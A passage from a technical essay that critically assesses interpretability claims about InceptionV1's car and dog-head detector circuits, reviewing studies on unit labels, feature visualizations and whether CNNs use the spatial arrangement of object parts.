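The learned weights of fc6 mattered little for the units' mirror-symmetric responses. Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the layer with a plain average over positions and got very similar scores. Their explanation is that each grid in the last convolutional layer roughly flips when the image flips, and flipping a grid doesn't change its average. When they kept only the image patches that mattered most and shuffled them, the units largely kept their mirror-symmetric responses. Having the right local features somewhere in the image was mostly enough to produce these responses.

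This shows that the jumble is a realistic alternative, but not that InceptionV1 uses it for dog heads. Farzmahdi and colleagues compare each unit's grid with the same unit's flipped grid. A left-facing head detector would do badly on that measure, because a mirrored photograph excites the right-facing detector instead. Averaging over positions therefore works only if individual units already respond to both directions, and a union over cases is one way to produce such units. InceptionV1 averages over all positions only after mixed5b, whereas 4b:418 combines the directions within a kernel that reaches 32 pixels to either side of its centre.

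Farzmahdi and colleagues also tested what makes a network respond the same way to an image and its mirror image. They trained two networks on the same photographs of house numbers, half of them mirrored. One had to give a digit and its mirror image the same label, and the other had to give them different labels. The first developed mirror-symmetric responses to faces, cars and other objects it had never seen, and the second did so much less. InceptionV1 had to meet the same requirement as the first network, because a dog keeps its label when it turns around. That requirement explains why its dog-head detectors became invariant, but detectors that responded to a jumble of parts would have met it equally well.

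### Routes around the left and right units

In a footnote, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the left- and right-facing units. InceptionV1 has no connections that skip a block, so these pathways must run through other units in each layer. For example, an eye or fur detector in mixed4a that responds regardless of direction can feed a head detector in mixed4b.

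The direct routes weaken the explanation based on the left-right circuit, because the final detector adds the input from both. Both are active on a normal photograph of a dog, so a strong response doesn't show which of them produced it. The direct routes may well be the jumble that the circuit was supposed to improve on.

How far the left-right circuit explains the detector depends on how its contribution compares with that of the direct routes. Suppose the bias is −3 and the circuit contributes 3 for a proper head facing either way and 0 for a jumble of head parts. If the direct routes contribute 1 in both cases, a proper head gives an activation of 1 and the jumble gives 0, so the detector needs the circuit to respond. If the direct routes contribute 6, a proper head gives 6 and the jumble gives 3, so the circuit only doubles a response that the loose parts produce without it. The kernels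 inside the circuit could be identical in both scenarios.

The direct routes could equally undermine the XOR-like behaviour. Even if evidence for both directions cancels inside the circuit, the direct routes still excite the detector, and in the second case it would fire at 3. This could also be how a frontal face activates the detector, in which case the response to frontal faces would come largely from the direct routes.

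*Zoom In* gives no figure for either part. The calculation described for the car detector would give one if the left- and right-facing units replaced the three car parts. For 4b:418, the four inputs shown in the close-up diagram account for 100 of the 12,800 expanded weights, or 0.8 percent.

### Compared with the car account

The car account describes a layout of parts, while the dog-head account describes an invariance. This may be partly because the objects differ. In the tests by Farzmahdi and colleagues, cars scored high on mirror symmetry from the first convolutional layer of AlexNet onwards, because a car's front and back are roughly alike and its side view resembles its own mirror image. A car detector can therefore do fairly well without distinguishing which way the car is pointing. A dog's profile looks very different from its mirror image, so a detector that uses the positions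 of the parts has to handle two arrangements.

The dog-head account explains more than the car account if it is right, but it could be wrong in more places. It relies on fourteen unit names instead of four, and each step leaves out many small weights. If the named units supplied half the excitation at each of three steps, a figure invented for illustration, only an eighth of the final excitation would trace back through named units at every step. The dog-head account has the advantage of mirror symmetry, which gives every kernel in one pathway a counterpart to check it against.

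Both accounts support the wiring claim better than the prediction claim. Olah and colleagues said they planned to analyse the dog-head circuit in depth in a future article, including by editing its weights. That article doesn't seem to have appeared. None of the nine articles Distill lists in the series is devoted to dog heads. The closest is the brief entry on flipped weights in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, from December 2020. Distill suspended publication in July 2021, though it allowed existing series to continue (Distill, 2021). Olah's slides mention one edit, the removal of a right-facing head-with-neck detector, but give no numbers for its effect.

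### Scale invariance in ResNet18

In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) later looked for the same general strategy in another network and for another kind of invariance, the ability to recognize a pattern at different sizes. In ResNet18, unlike in InceptionV1, each block adds its input to the result of its computation, unit by unit. Longon hypothesized that a unit's input carries a small version of a feature, the block computes a larger version, and the sum responds to both.

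He generated a feature visualization for each unit at three points: the block's input, its computed result before the addition, and its output after the addition. He counted a unit as scale-invariant if it met two criteria. First, enlarging the central half of the input's visualization to full size had to raise the activation of the computed result. Second, the output had to respond about equally to the visualizations for the input and the computed result, with the larger response less than 1.5 times the smaller.

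Longon examined seven blocks and found units that passed in four of them. Those four had 6, 2, 23 and 46 passing units, and the last two counts were about 18 percent of the units in their blocks. The features included cylinders in several orientations, a spotted texture and a complex curve. In the passing units, the photographs that most excited the input never overlapped with those that most excited the computed result, while those that most excited the output were often a mixture of the two. A union over cases should produce this pattern, but Longon didn't check how many units would pass by chance, for instance by pairing each input with the computed result of an unrelated unit.

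Longon then tested whether these units help the network recognize enlarged objects. In the two blocks with the most passing units, he fixed the output of every passing unit at its average and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs enlarged by cropping away 10 to 50 percent of their width and height. For comparison, he did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen units that had failed the criteria, ten times per block. The passing units might be more useful in general, so for one block he kept only random sets that, when fixed, lowered accuracy on normal-size photographs more than fixing the passing units did. Such sets were rare in the other block, so there he accepted sets that left accuracy at most 1 percent higher than fixing the passing units did.

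Compared with removing the random sets, removing the scale-invariant units did more damage on enlarged photographs than on normal ones. This difference was small but appeared at every degree of enlargement in both blocks. Longon calls the findings tentative. He notes that other mechanisms may also contribute to recognition across sizes and that his criteria rely only on synthetic images.

The study makes it more plausible that networks reach invariance by detecting cases separately and then combining them, but it supports the dog-head account only indirectly. ResNet18's architecture adds the small and large versions with equal weight, whereas InceptionV1 had to learn the flipped kernels of its combined units. Longon also didn't trace the weights that produce the small and large versions, and he suggests doing so as a more definitive test. Researchers have traced the weights in the dog-head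 circuit, but there is no published measurement of how much those weights matter.

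## What images show about the names given to units

The weights show that unit 4b:373 excites the car detector through the lower part of the kernel, but they don't show that 4b:373 detects wheels. The name "wheel detector" comes from looking at images. If that name is wrong, the kernel's layout stays the same but no longer explains how the network recognizes a car.

Unit 3b:372 could easily be misnamed. Its activations correlate most strongly with cats, but the unit appears to detect whiskers that point left. Both names fit many photographs of cats' faces, but they imply different responses to a cat facing away from the camera and to a seal. The choice of name also affects the explanation by parts. A later unit could combine whiskers with ears and eyes, whereas a cat detector in mixed3b would mean that the network had recognized the animal before assembling its parts. The architecture makes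 whiskers more plausible, because a mixed3b unit can depend on a patch at most 91 pixels wide (by the same arithmetic that gives 203 pixels for mixed4b), which is too small for most whole cats.

### The evidence for a dog-head detector

Among object detectors, Olah and colleagues argue most explicitly for the name of the pose-invariant dog-head unit. Its feature visualization has an impossible geometry but still helps show what excites the unit, and the dataset examples agree. Olah and colleagues consider the two together a strong argument because the visualization indicates what causes the unit to activate, while the dataset examples test how it behaves in practice and could reveal a second kind of thing that excites it.

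*Zoom In* also suggests rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles and recording the unit's response, but reports no results from such a test. The test would be worth doing because a rendered head can turn while its fur, lighting and background stay the same. It could also show whether the response dips when the head faces the camera, which the weights do not settle. It would show little about what else excites the unit, since every image would contain a dog's head.

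### Precision and recall

The usual dataset examples for a unit are the photographs that activate it most strongly, perhaps nine of the roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet's training set. They therefore leave out photographs that should activate the unit but don't.

Precision and recall cover what the top examples leave out. Precision is the share of the photographs exciting a unit that fit its label, and recall is the share of the photographs fitting the label that excite the unit. Both depend on the threshold an activation must pass for the unit to count as firing. In an invented example, we test a supposed wheel detector on 10,000 photographs, 400 of which show a wheel.

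| Threshold | Photographs on which the unit fires | Of these, photographs with a wheel | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 250 | 200 | 80% | 50% |
| Low | 2,000 | 380 | 19% | 95% |

The nine photographs that activate the unit most strongly could all show wheels without revealing the 200 wheels it misses at the high threshold or the 1,620 false alarms at the low one. Both kinds of error matter when explaining the car detector by its parts. When the unit misses a wheel, the car detector lacks that evidence. Even a weak false alarm adds to the car detector's sum, because the next layer uses every activation above zero.

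Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that checking only the strongest examples favours labels that are too broad. They imagine a unit that fires for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires for the dogs and the cat. "Animal" fits all three of those pictures just as well as "pet" does, and only the other three pictures reveal that it is too broad. (They treat the label as predicting the unit rather than the reverse, so they swap the terms "precision" and "recall".)

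They then tested 18 ways of scoring a label by introducing errors into correct labels. In one test they randomly deleted half of the label's positive cases, and in the other they doubled the number by adding random cases. A sound score should drop in both tests. Only five of the 18 did, including the correlation between label and activation. The score based only on strongly activating images never dropped when they added random cases.

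Some units with object names do badly on these measures. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) examined units that an earlier automatic method had labelled as object detectors, including 15 "bus" units in mixed4e of GoogLeNet. Between 98 and 100 percent of bus photographs activated these units, but so did 72 to 97 percent of the other photographs. The units' precision ranged from 0 to 58 percent. Gale and colleagues conclude that image classifiers don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

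That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. A good wheel detector would have low precision as a bus detector, so the result is evidence against the label "bus", but another label might fit better. The units could still respond much more strongly to buses than to anything else. However, the result shows that "detector" can overstate what a unit does if it responds at least a little to most photographs.

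### Labels for weaker activations

Labeling weaker activations separately is one way to find out what they mean. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) did this for the last layer of ResNet18 in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Earlier methods of this type used only the highest 0.5 percent of a unit's activations, whereas La Rosa and colleagues sorted all the activations above zero into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "building or sky", whose outlines in a set of annotated photographs best matched the places where the unit's activation fell in that range.

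Some labels appeared often in the lower ranges, mostly combinations of colours such as "black or blue or grey". The search gave the same kind of label to units in untrained networks, so these are the default labels it returns when activations carry no particular meaning. The table gives the share of 128 units with a default label, and two averages that correspond to precision and recall, measured by area instead of by photograph.

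| Activation range | Units with a default label | Share of the activated area that fits the label | Share of the label's area with activations in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 93% | 54% | 34% |
| 2 | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| 3 | 1% | 33% | 16% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 15% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0% | 22% | 18% |

The high figures in the first row mean little, because a label made of common colours covers much of any photograph. In the strongest range, where labels are most specific, the best label the search found covers only 22 percent of the area where the unit is that active. Part of the mismatch must come from late layers, whose grids are too coarse to follow an object's outline. The annotated photographs may also lack the right concept.

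A unit can respond to different things at different activation strengths. Unit 455 responded to streets in all five activation ranges, in more specific settings as the activation rose. Unit 368 matched windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 percent of the 128 units to be polysemantic, meaning that some of their labels across the five ranges were unrelated, compared with 31 percent in an earlier study that used only the top range. They warn that this judgement is subjective. Giving each unit five labels instead of one also makes an odd label more likely.

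If units in mixed4b behave like this, 4b:373 could detect wheels when it activates at full strength and something vaguer when it activates at half strength. The parts account would then be accurate for the clearest photographs of cars and less accurate for ordinary ones.

### What people can predict from reference images

If visualizations reveal what a unit responds to, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski (2020) asked participants which of two photographs excites a unit more. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time when guided by feature visualizations, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident when guided by photographs that strongly activate the unit.

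*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task to test the claim that visualizations isolate causes. For each unit, taken from one of nine layers of InceptionV1, a participant saw nine reference images and then two copies of a photograph that strongly excites the unit. A plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covered part of each copy, placed where it reduced the unit's activation most in one and least in the other. The participant had to pick the copy that excited the unit more.

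| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | about 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mix of photographs and visualizations | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Visualizations added about eight percentage points to what people could guess without them, and photographs helped almost as much. Of the 323 online participants recruited, fifty contributed to each condition. Always picking the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right 63 percent of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores.

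The test is hard for reasons that have little to do with names. The square has a fixed shape and covers a sixth of the image, which can be much more than the part that matters. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect, and it ranged from below chance to nearly perfect across units. Zimmermann and colleagues drew their units from the 3×3 and pooling branches, which by the count used earlier contain the windows, wheels and car-body units of mixed4b, but not the car detector or the dog-head units. We can't tell from an average over such varied units whether the windows, wheels and car-body units are among the easy ones.

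In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found a flaw in the easier kind of test. They repeated a two-choice experiment in which participants see images that excite a unit strongly and images that excite it least, but replaced the first set with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they scored 60 percent for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer (a newer kind of network), apparently because they could rule out the answer that resembled the images that excite the unit least. Measuring how much this contributed to the 82 percent would require repeating the control on the same units.

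Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two others, in which participants either clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. Across six vision transformers, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 came last in the clicking test, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. These features were learned combinations of units in the networks' final layers, which makes them quite different from a mixed4b unit, but the results still give a reason to distrust the feeling that a unit's name is obvious.

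### Visualizations and photographs inside the network

A visualization could mislead even a careful viewer if it excites the unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), using the units of the last layer because each has a known category. For every layer, they measured how similar the activations were between photographs of the same category, between photographs of different categories, and between photographs of a category and the visualization made for it. They scaled the results so that the first similarity was 1 and the second was 0.

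The similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class was near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for a visualization of a cat unit differed from those for a photograph of a cat about as much as the activations for a photograph of an airplane did. The similarity rose only in the last third of the network.

This weakens the causal argument for visualizations. Everything in a visualization did raise the unit's activation, but the same things may not raise it in a photograph. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to the units in the parts accounts, because Geirhos and colleagues tested only last-layer units, and a visualization of a mixed4b unit passes through fewer layers before it reaches its target.

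Knowing which images excite a unit most and least, and how strongly, doesn't guarantee that someone can predict even whether another image's activation will be closer to the top or the bottom of the range. The proof shows that a very different function could have the same two extremes, but not that trained networks often contain such functions. Anyone who can modify a network can also deliberately make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it handles photographs.

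Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always in combination with other evidence such as dataset examples. Olah and colleagues would agree about combining the evidence. They respond to doubts about visualizations or dataset examples by arguing that each can be used to check the other, since they fail for different reasons. This check worked for the fur-texture unit 4a:143.

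The reply is sound but limited, because both methods usually show only what activates a unit most strongly. Agreement between them provides no evidence about recall and little about weaker activations. *Feature Visualization* notes that dataset examples could be taken from the whole range of activations, whereas optimization generally gives one extreme. Drawing examples from every level would make the check considerably stronger. Combining the two methods also gave no measurable benefit in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, where people who saw five photographs and four visualizations did no better than people who saw only one kind of image.

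Newer visualization methods stay closer to real photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations in selected layers have the same distribution as they do for real images, rather than maximizing the activation. For a unit inside the network, those real images are the patches that activate it most. In a study, 58 participants found the results easier to understand than those of older methods. The method still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, which is a drawback for studying how windows sit above wheels. It also gives up some of the independence from dataset examples that the defenders' reply relies on, because a visualization built from the top examples will tend to lead to the same mistakes.

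### Automatic labels

Automatic methods can score a label on thousands of images, more than anyone checks by eye. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) search for the label with the highest AUC, which is the chance that a random image showing the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. On GoogLeNet's output units, whose correct labels are known, their method found the right label 82.2 percent of the time. Network Dissection, an older method that compares activations with the outlines of objects, found it 19.7 percent of the time.

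Hidden units are harder to name, because the right label may not be on the list. The method of Bykov and colleagues labelled one unit of ResNet18 "African chameleon". When they added images with Chinese watermarks to the collection, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. A long list has too many combinations of concepts to try them all, so the usual search takes shortcuts. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found that when concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 percent of the labels from this search were not the best available.

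*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does not limit the labels to a fixed list. Its method starts from ten ImageNet categories, including the five that excite the unit most. A language model then proposes a new label, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the method records how strongly they excite the unit. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the method chooses the label with the highest average activation. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". About a quarter of the chosen labels were new proposals from the language model.

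LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95 across several networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that chooses labels from a list. However, AUC is one of the scores that failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, because it can be high even for a poor label when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show the concept. With an AUC of 0.95, a photograph of the concept is outranked, on average, by 5 percent of the other 9,900, or 495 photographs.

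Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also report a correlation, which did pass. They had another model rate how well each photograph in a dataset fits the label, and compared the ratings with the unit's activations. The average correlation was about 0.05, the highest of the four methods they compared. That accounts for about 0.2 percent of the variation in activation. The ratings probably vary a lot among photographs that don't show the concept at all, which would lower the correlation. Even so, the two scores together suggest that a label can name something that reliably activates a unit and still predict very little about its activation on ordinary photographs.

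LINE's main tests cover late layers of ResNets and vision transformers, and Olah and colleagues give neither precision nor recall for the windows, wheels and car-body units. The most useful comparison for the car account would be between "wheel" and "lower part of a car" as names for 4b:373. Most wheels in photographs belong to vehicles, so the top examples could look alike under either name. Photographs of loose tyres and wheelchairs, and of cars with their wheels out of the frame, would help show which name fits better. If the unit fired for the cars but did not fire for the tyres, "lower part of a car" would be the better name.

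## Whether the arrangement of parts matters

If the units are named correctly, so that 4b:237 detects windows and 4b:373 detects wheels, the kernels imply that 4c:447 responds best to windows above wheels. They also imply that the head-with-neck units need the head on the correct side of the neck. A picture with its parts intact but in the wrong places should therefore excite these units much less than an ordinary photograph.

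The rival hypothesis is that the network mostly adds up local evidence, so a wheel, a window or a patch of shiny paint counts towards "car" wherever it appears in the image. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) gives the extreme example of a picture of five unconnected wheels, which such a model would score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

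| Picture | If arrangement matters | If the network adds up local evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | strong response | strong response |
| Same parts, wheels above windows | much weaker | about as strong |
| Wheels missing | weaker | weaker |
| Extra wheels scattered around the car | no stronger | stronger |

Removing a part weakens the response under both hypotheses, so an experiment has to move parts to distinguish the hypotheses. The distance moved also matters. A patch large enough to hold a whole car contains the arrangement of its parts, so a claim that a detector uses "local" information needs to specify a size. The kernels of 4c:447 span 64 pixels from top row to bottom row, so 64 pixels is a useful distance for comparing the experiments.

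### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge built a classifier that cannot use arrangement over long distances. They took ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and replaced most of its 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, so that each position in the last layer depends on a patch of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The new network, BagNet, scores every patch for each of the 1,000 categories and averages the scores, so the position of a patch does not affect the average.

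With 17-pixel patches, the BagNet ranked the correct category among its top five for 80.5 percent of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches the figure was 87.6 percent, compared with about 93 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. BagNets relied on some odd evidence, often recognizing the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

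So a network can do most of the ImageNet task without relating a window to a wheel 64 pixels below it. This doesn't show that ordinary networks work that way, and Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that they do. They synthesized versions of photographs that kept the local texture but scrambled the layout. The accuracy of VGG-16, a plain 16-layer network, dropped only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent on them. The synthesis method doesn't work for ResNets, so they couldn't be compared in the same way.

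Their other check was whether evidence from separate parts adds up. In a BagNet, masking several well-separated patches together lowers a category's score by exactly the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. If a detector needed both windows and wheels, masking either part would silence it, so the separate drops would add up to twice the joint drop. VGG-16 was close to additive for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks were less so. VGG-16 is therefore the most favorable case for the local-evidence hypothesis and a poor guide to the other networks.

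### Texture, shape and arrangement

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known challenge to the parts-based explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They called the hierarchy of edges, parts and objects the "shape hypothesis" and proposed a "texture hypothesis" as the alternative. To test the two, they had people and networks classify 1,280 images into 16 categories. Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

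Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9 percent for people, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, the architecture in which the car and dog-head detectors were described, and 22.1 percent for ResNet-50. The share depended on the training data, rising to 81 percent when Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings.

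This is weaker evidence about the car detector than it seems. A network could recognize wheels by their shape while ignoring where they are. Many of the texture images for man-made objects also showed the same object repeated, such as rows of bottles. If the car textures were like that, they contained small cars with windows above wheels, so an answer counted as "texture" could still have depended on the arrangement of parts.

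Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise further objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture cue included colour and bits of contour. It also filled the background, so it covered far more of the image than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

They weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They cut images into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the tiles, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

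| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. This conclusion is fair and corrects the earlier claim, but it barely weakens the local-evidence hypothesis. Shuffling the 3×3 grid of tiles, each about 75 pixels wide, puts large pieces of an object in the wrong places, yet the older ResNet-50 kept five sixths of its accuracy. That figure may overstate how well the network tolerates shuffling, since most of the 800 images were those a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and such images probably contain plenty of redundant evidence.

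The collapse under the 6×6 shuffle looks like evidence for arrangement, but I don't think it can be used that way.

Tiles 37 pixels wide cut through the wheels and windows themselves. Even a BagNet would do worse, because only about 2 percent of the 33-pixel patches in an image fit inside a single tile of the 6×6 grid, compared with about 44 percent for the 3×3 grid. The rest cross a seam between tiles and contain a mixture that would not occur in a photograph.

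### Moving features without cutting pixels

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided seams by scrambling features inside the network. They trained a base network whose last layer depends on small patches of the image, then froze it. They used its output to train a second network that could combine features from the whole image. Between the two networks, they either left the features in place or moved them to other positions.

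On ImageNet, the second network improved accuracy when the features were in their original positions. Training it on features in a fixed scrambled order removed the improvement, so the improvement had come from the arrangement. Scrambling a trained network's features across the whole image also did much more harm than swapping them between neighbouring positions.

Scrambling lowered scores much more for some categories than for others. For the base network with 11-pixel patches, some categories kept 91 percent of their score and others only 5 percent. Scores for zebras and brain coral hardly fell, while those for electric locomotives, horse carts and water towers fell sharply. Larger patches greatly reduced the harm to the sensitive categories, because a single patch then held enough of the object. Even for line drawings, which have no texture, patches wider than 47 pixels brought little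 further gain. Farahat and colleagues conclude that networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, but they found no sign that networks capture an object's overall shape.

That conclusion fits a detector that combines parts over a few dozen pixels. The list of categories also suggests that arrangement may matter more for vehicles than for animals, many of which have distinctive fur or markings. In a separate collection of animal photographs, every category kept at least 61 percent of its score. If the same holds for InceptionV1, its output may depend less on how the parts of a dog's head are arranged than on how the parts of a car are, even though the dog-head circuit is more elaborate.

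### The same pieces as two different objects

Another way to avoid the problem of seams is to make both arrangements look natural. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square pieces, each 64 pixels wide, that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network scores a point only if it correctly names both animals from nine options, so guessing succeeds on about one pair in 81.

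A model that only added up evidence from within the pieces would get the same total for both pictures, so it would give them the same label and never get a pair right. BagNets came close to this, getting between one and four of the 72 pairs right. ResNet-50 got 12 pairs, or 16.7 percent, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels got 17. A transformer of the same size trained to match images with text got 56, with similar accuracy on ImageNet. A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), describes convolutional networks trained on labels as failing the test even when their ImageNet accuracy matches that of the successful models.

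It is a little harsh to say that ResNet-50 failed, because the 12 pairs it got right required something that patches of up to 33 pixels don't supply. The pictures also imitate paintings in black on a grey background, which may be hard for a network trained on photographs, however it treats arrangement. A network that recognized 41 percent of the pictures, independently of how they were paired, would get both pictures right in 17 percent of the pairs.

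A comparison of activations makes the low score more convincing. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar the activations were for pictures made of the same pieces and for pictures of the same animal made of different pieces. In ResNet-50, the pictures that shared pieces had more similar activations in every layer, including the last. In one of the best transformers, the pictures that shared an animal had more similar activations by the later layers.

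The pieces of an anagram differ from windows and wheels because rearranging them can change what they depict. A piece of a wolf's back may become part of an elephant's leg, so the network has to interpret it differently in each picture. In the car account, only the window's position changes. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that they test whole-object configuration, not how networks compose objects from parts.

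Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, had used a simpler rearrangement. They cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves, which keeps most of the local outline. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), networks didn't share people's sensitivity to the change, and modifications meant to make them more brain-like didn't help. However, a silhouette doesn't show a car's windows, and flipping half of a symmetrical shape leaves it unchanged.

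Convolutional networks learn how parts are arranged when their task requires it. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, studied two networks trained to identify people, one of them a later relative of InceptionV1. Changing the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, altered the networks' final description of a face more than replacing the eyes or mouth with another person's. The spacing changes also altered the pixels more, but the difference was larger in the networks' descriptions than in the pixels. All faces have the same parts, so spacing helps to tell them apart. Strehle and colleagues note that the positions of a house's windows, by contrast, do little to help a network recognize it as a house.

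### The classifier's output and a single unit

Nearly all of these experiments measure the network's output or the activations of a whole layer, whereas the car account is about one unit in the middle of the network. For several reasons, that unit's kernels can be as sensitive to position as they look even if the output barely depends on how the parts are arranged.

Other units also supply evidence for cars. Suppose a photograph gives "car" a score of 12 and the next category a score of 6, and 4c:447 contributes 2 of the 12. If moving the wheels switches the unit from fully active to off, the "car" score falls to 10 and the classifier still answers "car", so accuracy doesn't change.

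Size also matters, because a small car can fit inside one 75-pixel tile, with its windows above its wheels. Shuffling the tiles then moves the car without rearranging its parts. The car unit fires in a new place, but the network's final averaging over positions largely discards that location. A classifier can therefore tolerate the shuffling of large pieces even when many of its units depend on the arrangement inside each piece.

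Sensitivity can also appear in the middle of a network and vanish later. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* describes an experiment on VGG-16 with objects cut either at a natural boundary between parts or elsewhere. To people, an object cut at a natural boundary looks more like the original than one cut elsewhere. The intermediate layers of VGG-16 showed the same effect, and later layers showed the reverse. The experiment tested the boundaries between parts rather than their arrangement, but the network's output would have been a poor guide to its middle layers.

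A classifier's failure on shuffled images also doesn't show that 4c:447 is sensitive to arrangement, because other units may be responsible. So the BagNet and anagram results don't refute the car account, and the cases in which networks do use arrangement don't confirm it.

### Moving the parts and recording the unit

The direct test is to move the wheels in pictures of cars and record how strongly 4c:447 activates. No test of this kind appears to have been published for 4c:447 or the dog-head units. It would take little computing but some care to design.

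The network applies the detector at every position, so the experimenter has to record its whole 14×14 grid. Suppose a rearranged car has its wheels 48 pixels above its windows. At some position the windows are in the top row of the kernel and the wheels are outside it, so the windows excite the unit and nothing inhibits it. If windows alone are enough to make the unit fire, it will fire for the rearranged car despite its positional kernels. The experimenter should therefore compare the rearranged car with pictures that contain only the windows or only the wheels. Arrangement matters to the extent that the intact car excites the unit more than the rearranged one does, and the single-part pictures show how much of the response to the rearranged car one part could produce.

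Cutting and pasting parts of an image can itself activate a unit. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, tested models on photographs of objects that happen to look like faces, then cut the face-like region into 64 tiles and shuffled them. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, labeled 59 percent of the intact regions human and 25 percent of the shuffled ones, as would be expected if it used the arrangement. One version of CLIP, which matches images with text, labeled 19 percent of the intact regions human and 86 percent of the shuffled ones. When the categories were worded differently, shuffling made the same version of CLIP choose "human" less often. A rise or fall after shuffling can therefore have causes unrelated to the parts.

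One control for the car would be to cut out the wheels and paste them back in the same place. Another would be to move an equally large piece of road. Rendering a 3D model of a car with its wheels in the wrong place would avoid the seams left by pasting. Studies of faces have a fuller set of conditions that could be copied. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* uses 100 images each of normal faces, eyes alone, faces without features, faces with rearranged features and upside-down faces.

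The experimenter should also record the windows, wheels and car-body units. If the wheels unit stops firing when the wheels move, the car detector has lost an input, so its weaker response is not evidence about its own kernels. This could well happen, since the wheels unit may respond only to wheels underneath a car.

A version of the method used by Farahat and colleagues would distinguish between the two explanations. It would compute the activations of mixed4b for an ordinary photograph of a car, shift the grid of 4b:373 upwards by a few positions, leave the other 511 units unchanged, and recompute 4c:447. This tests the kernels on realistic activations, with the intermediate ReLU included and no seams. If moving the wheels in the picture weakens 4c:447 much more than shifting the grid does, earlier layers have probably already combined the wheels with their surroundings.

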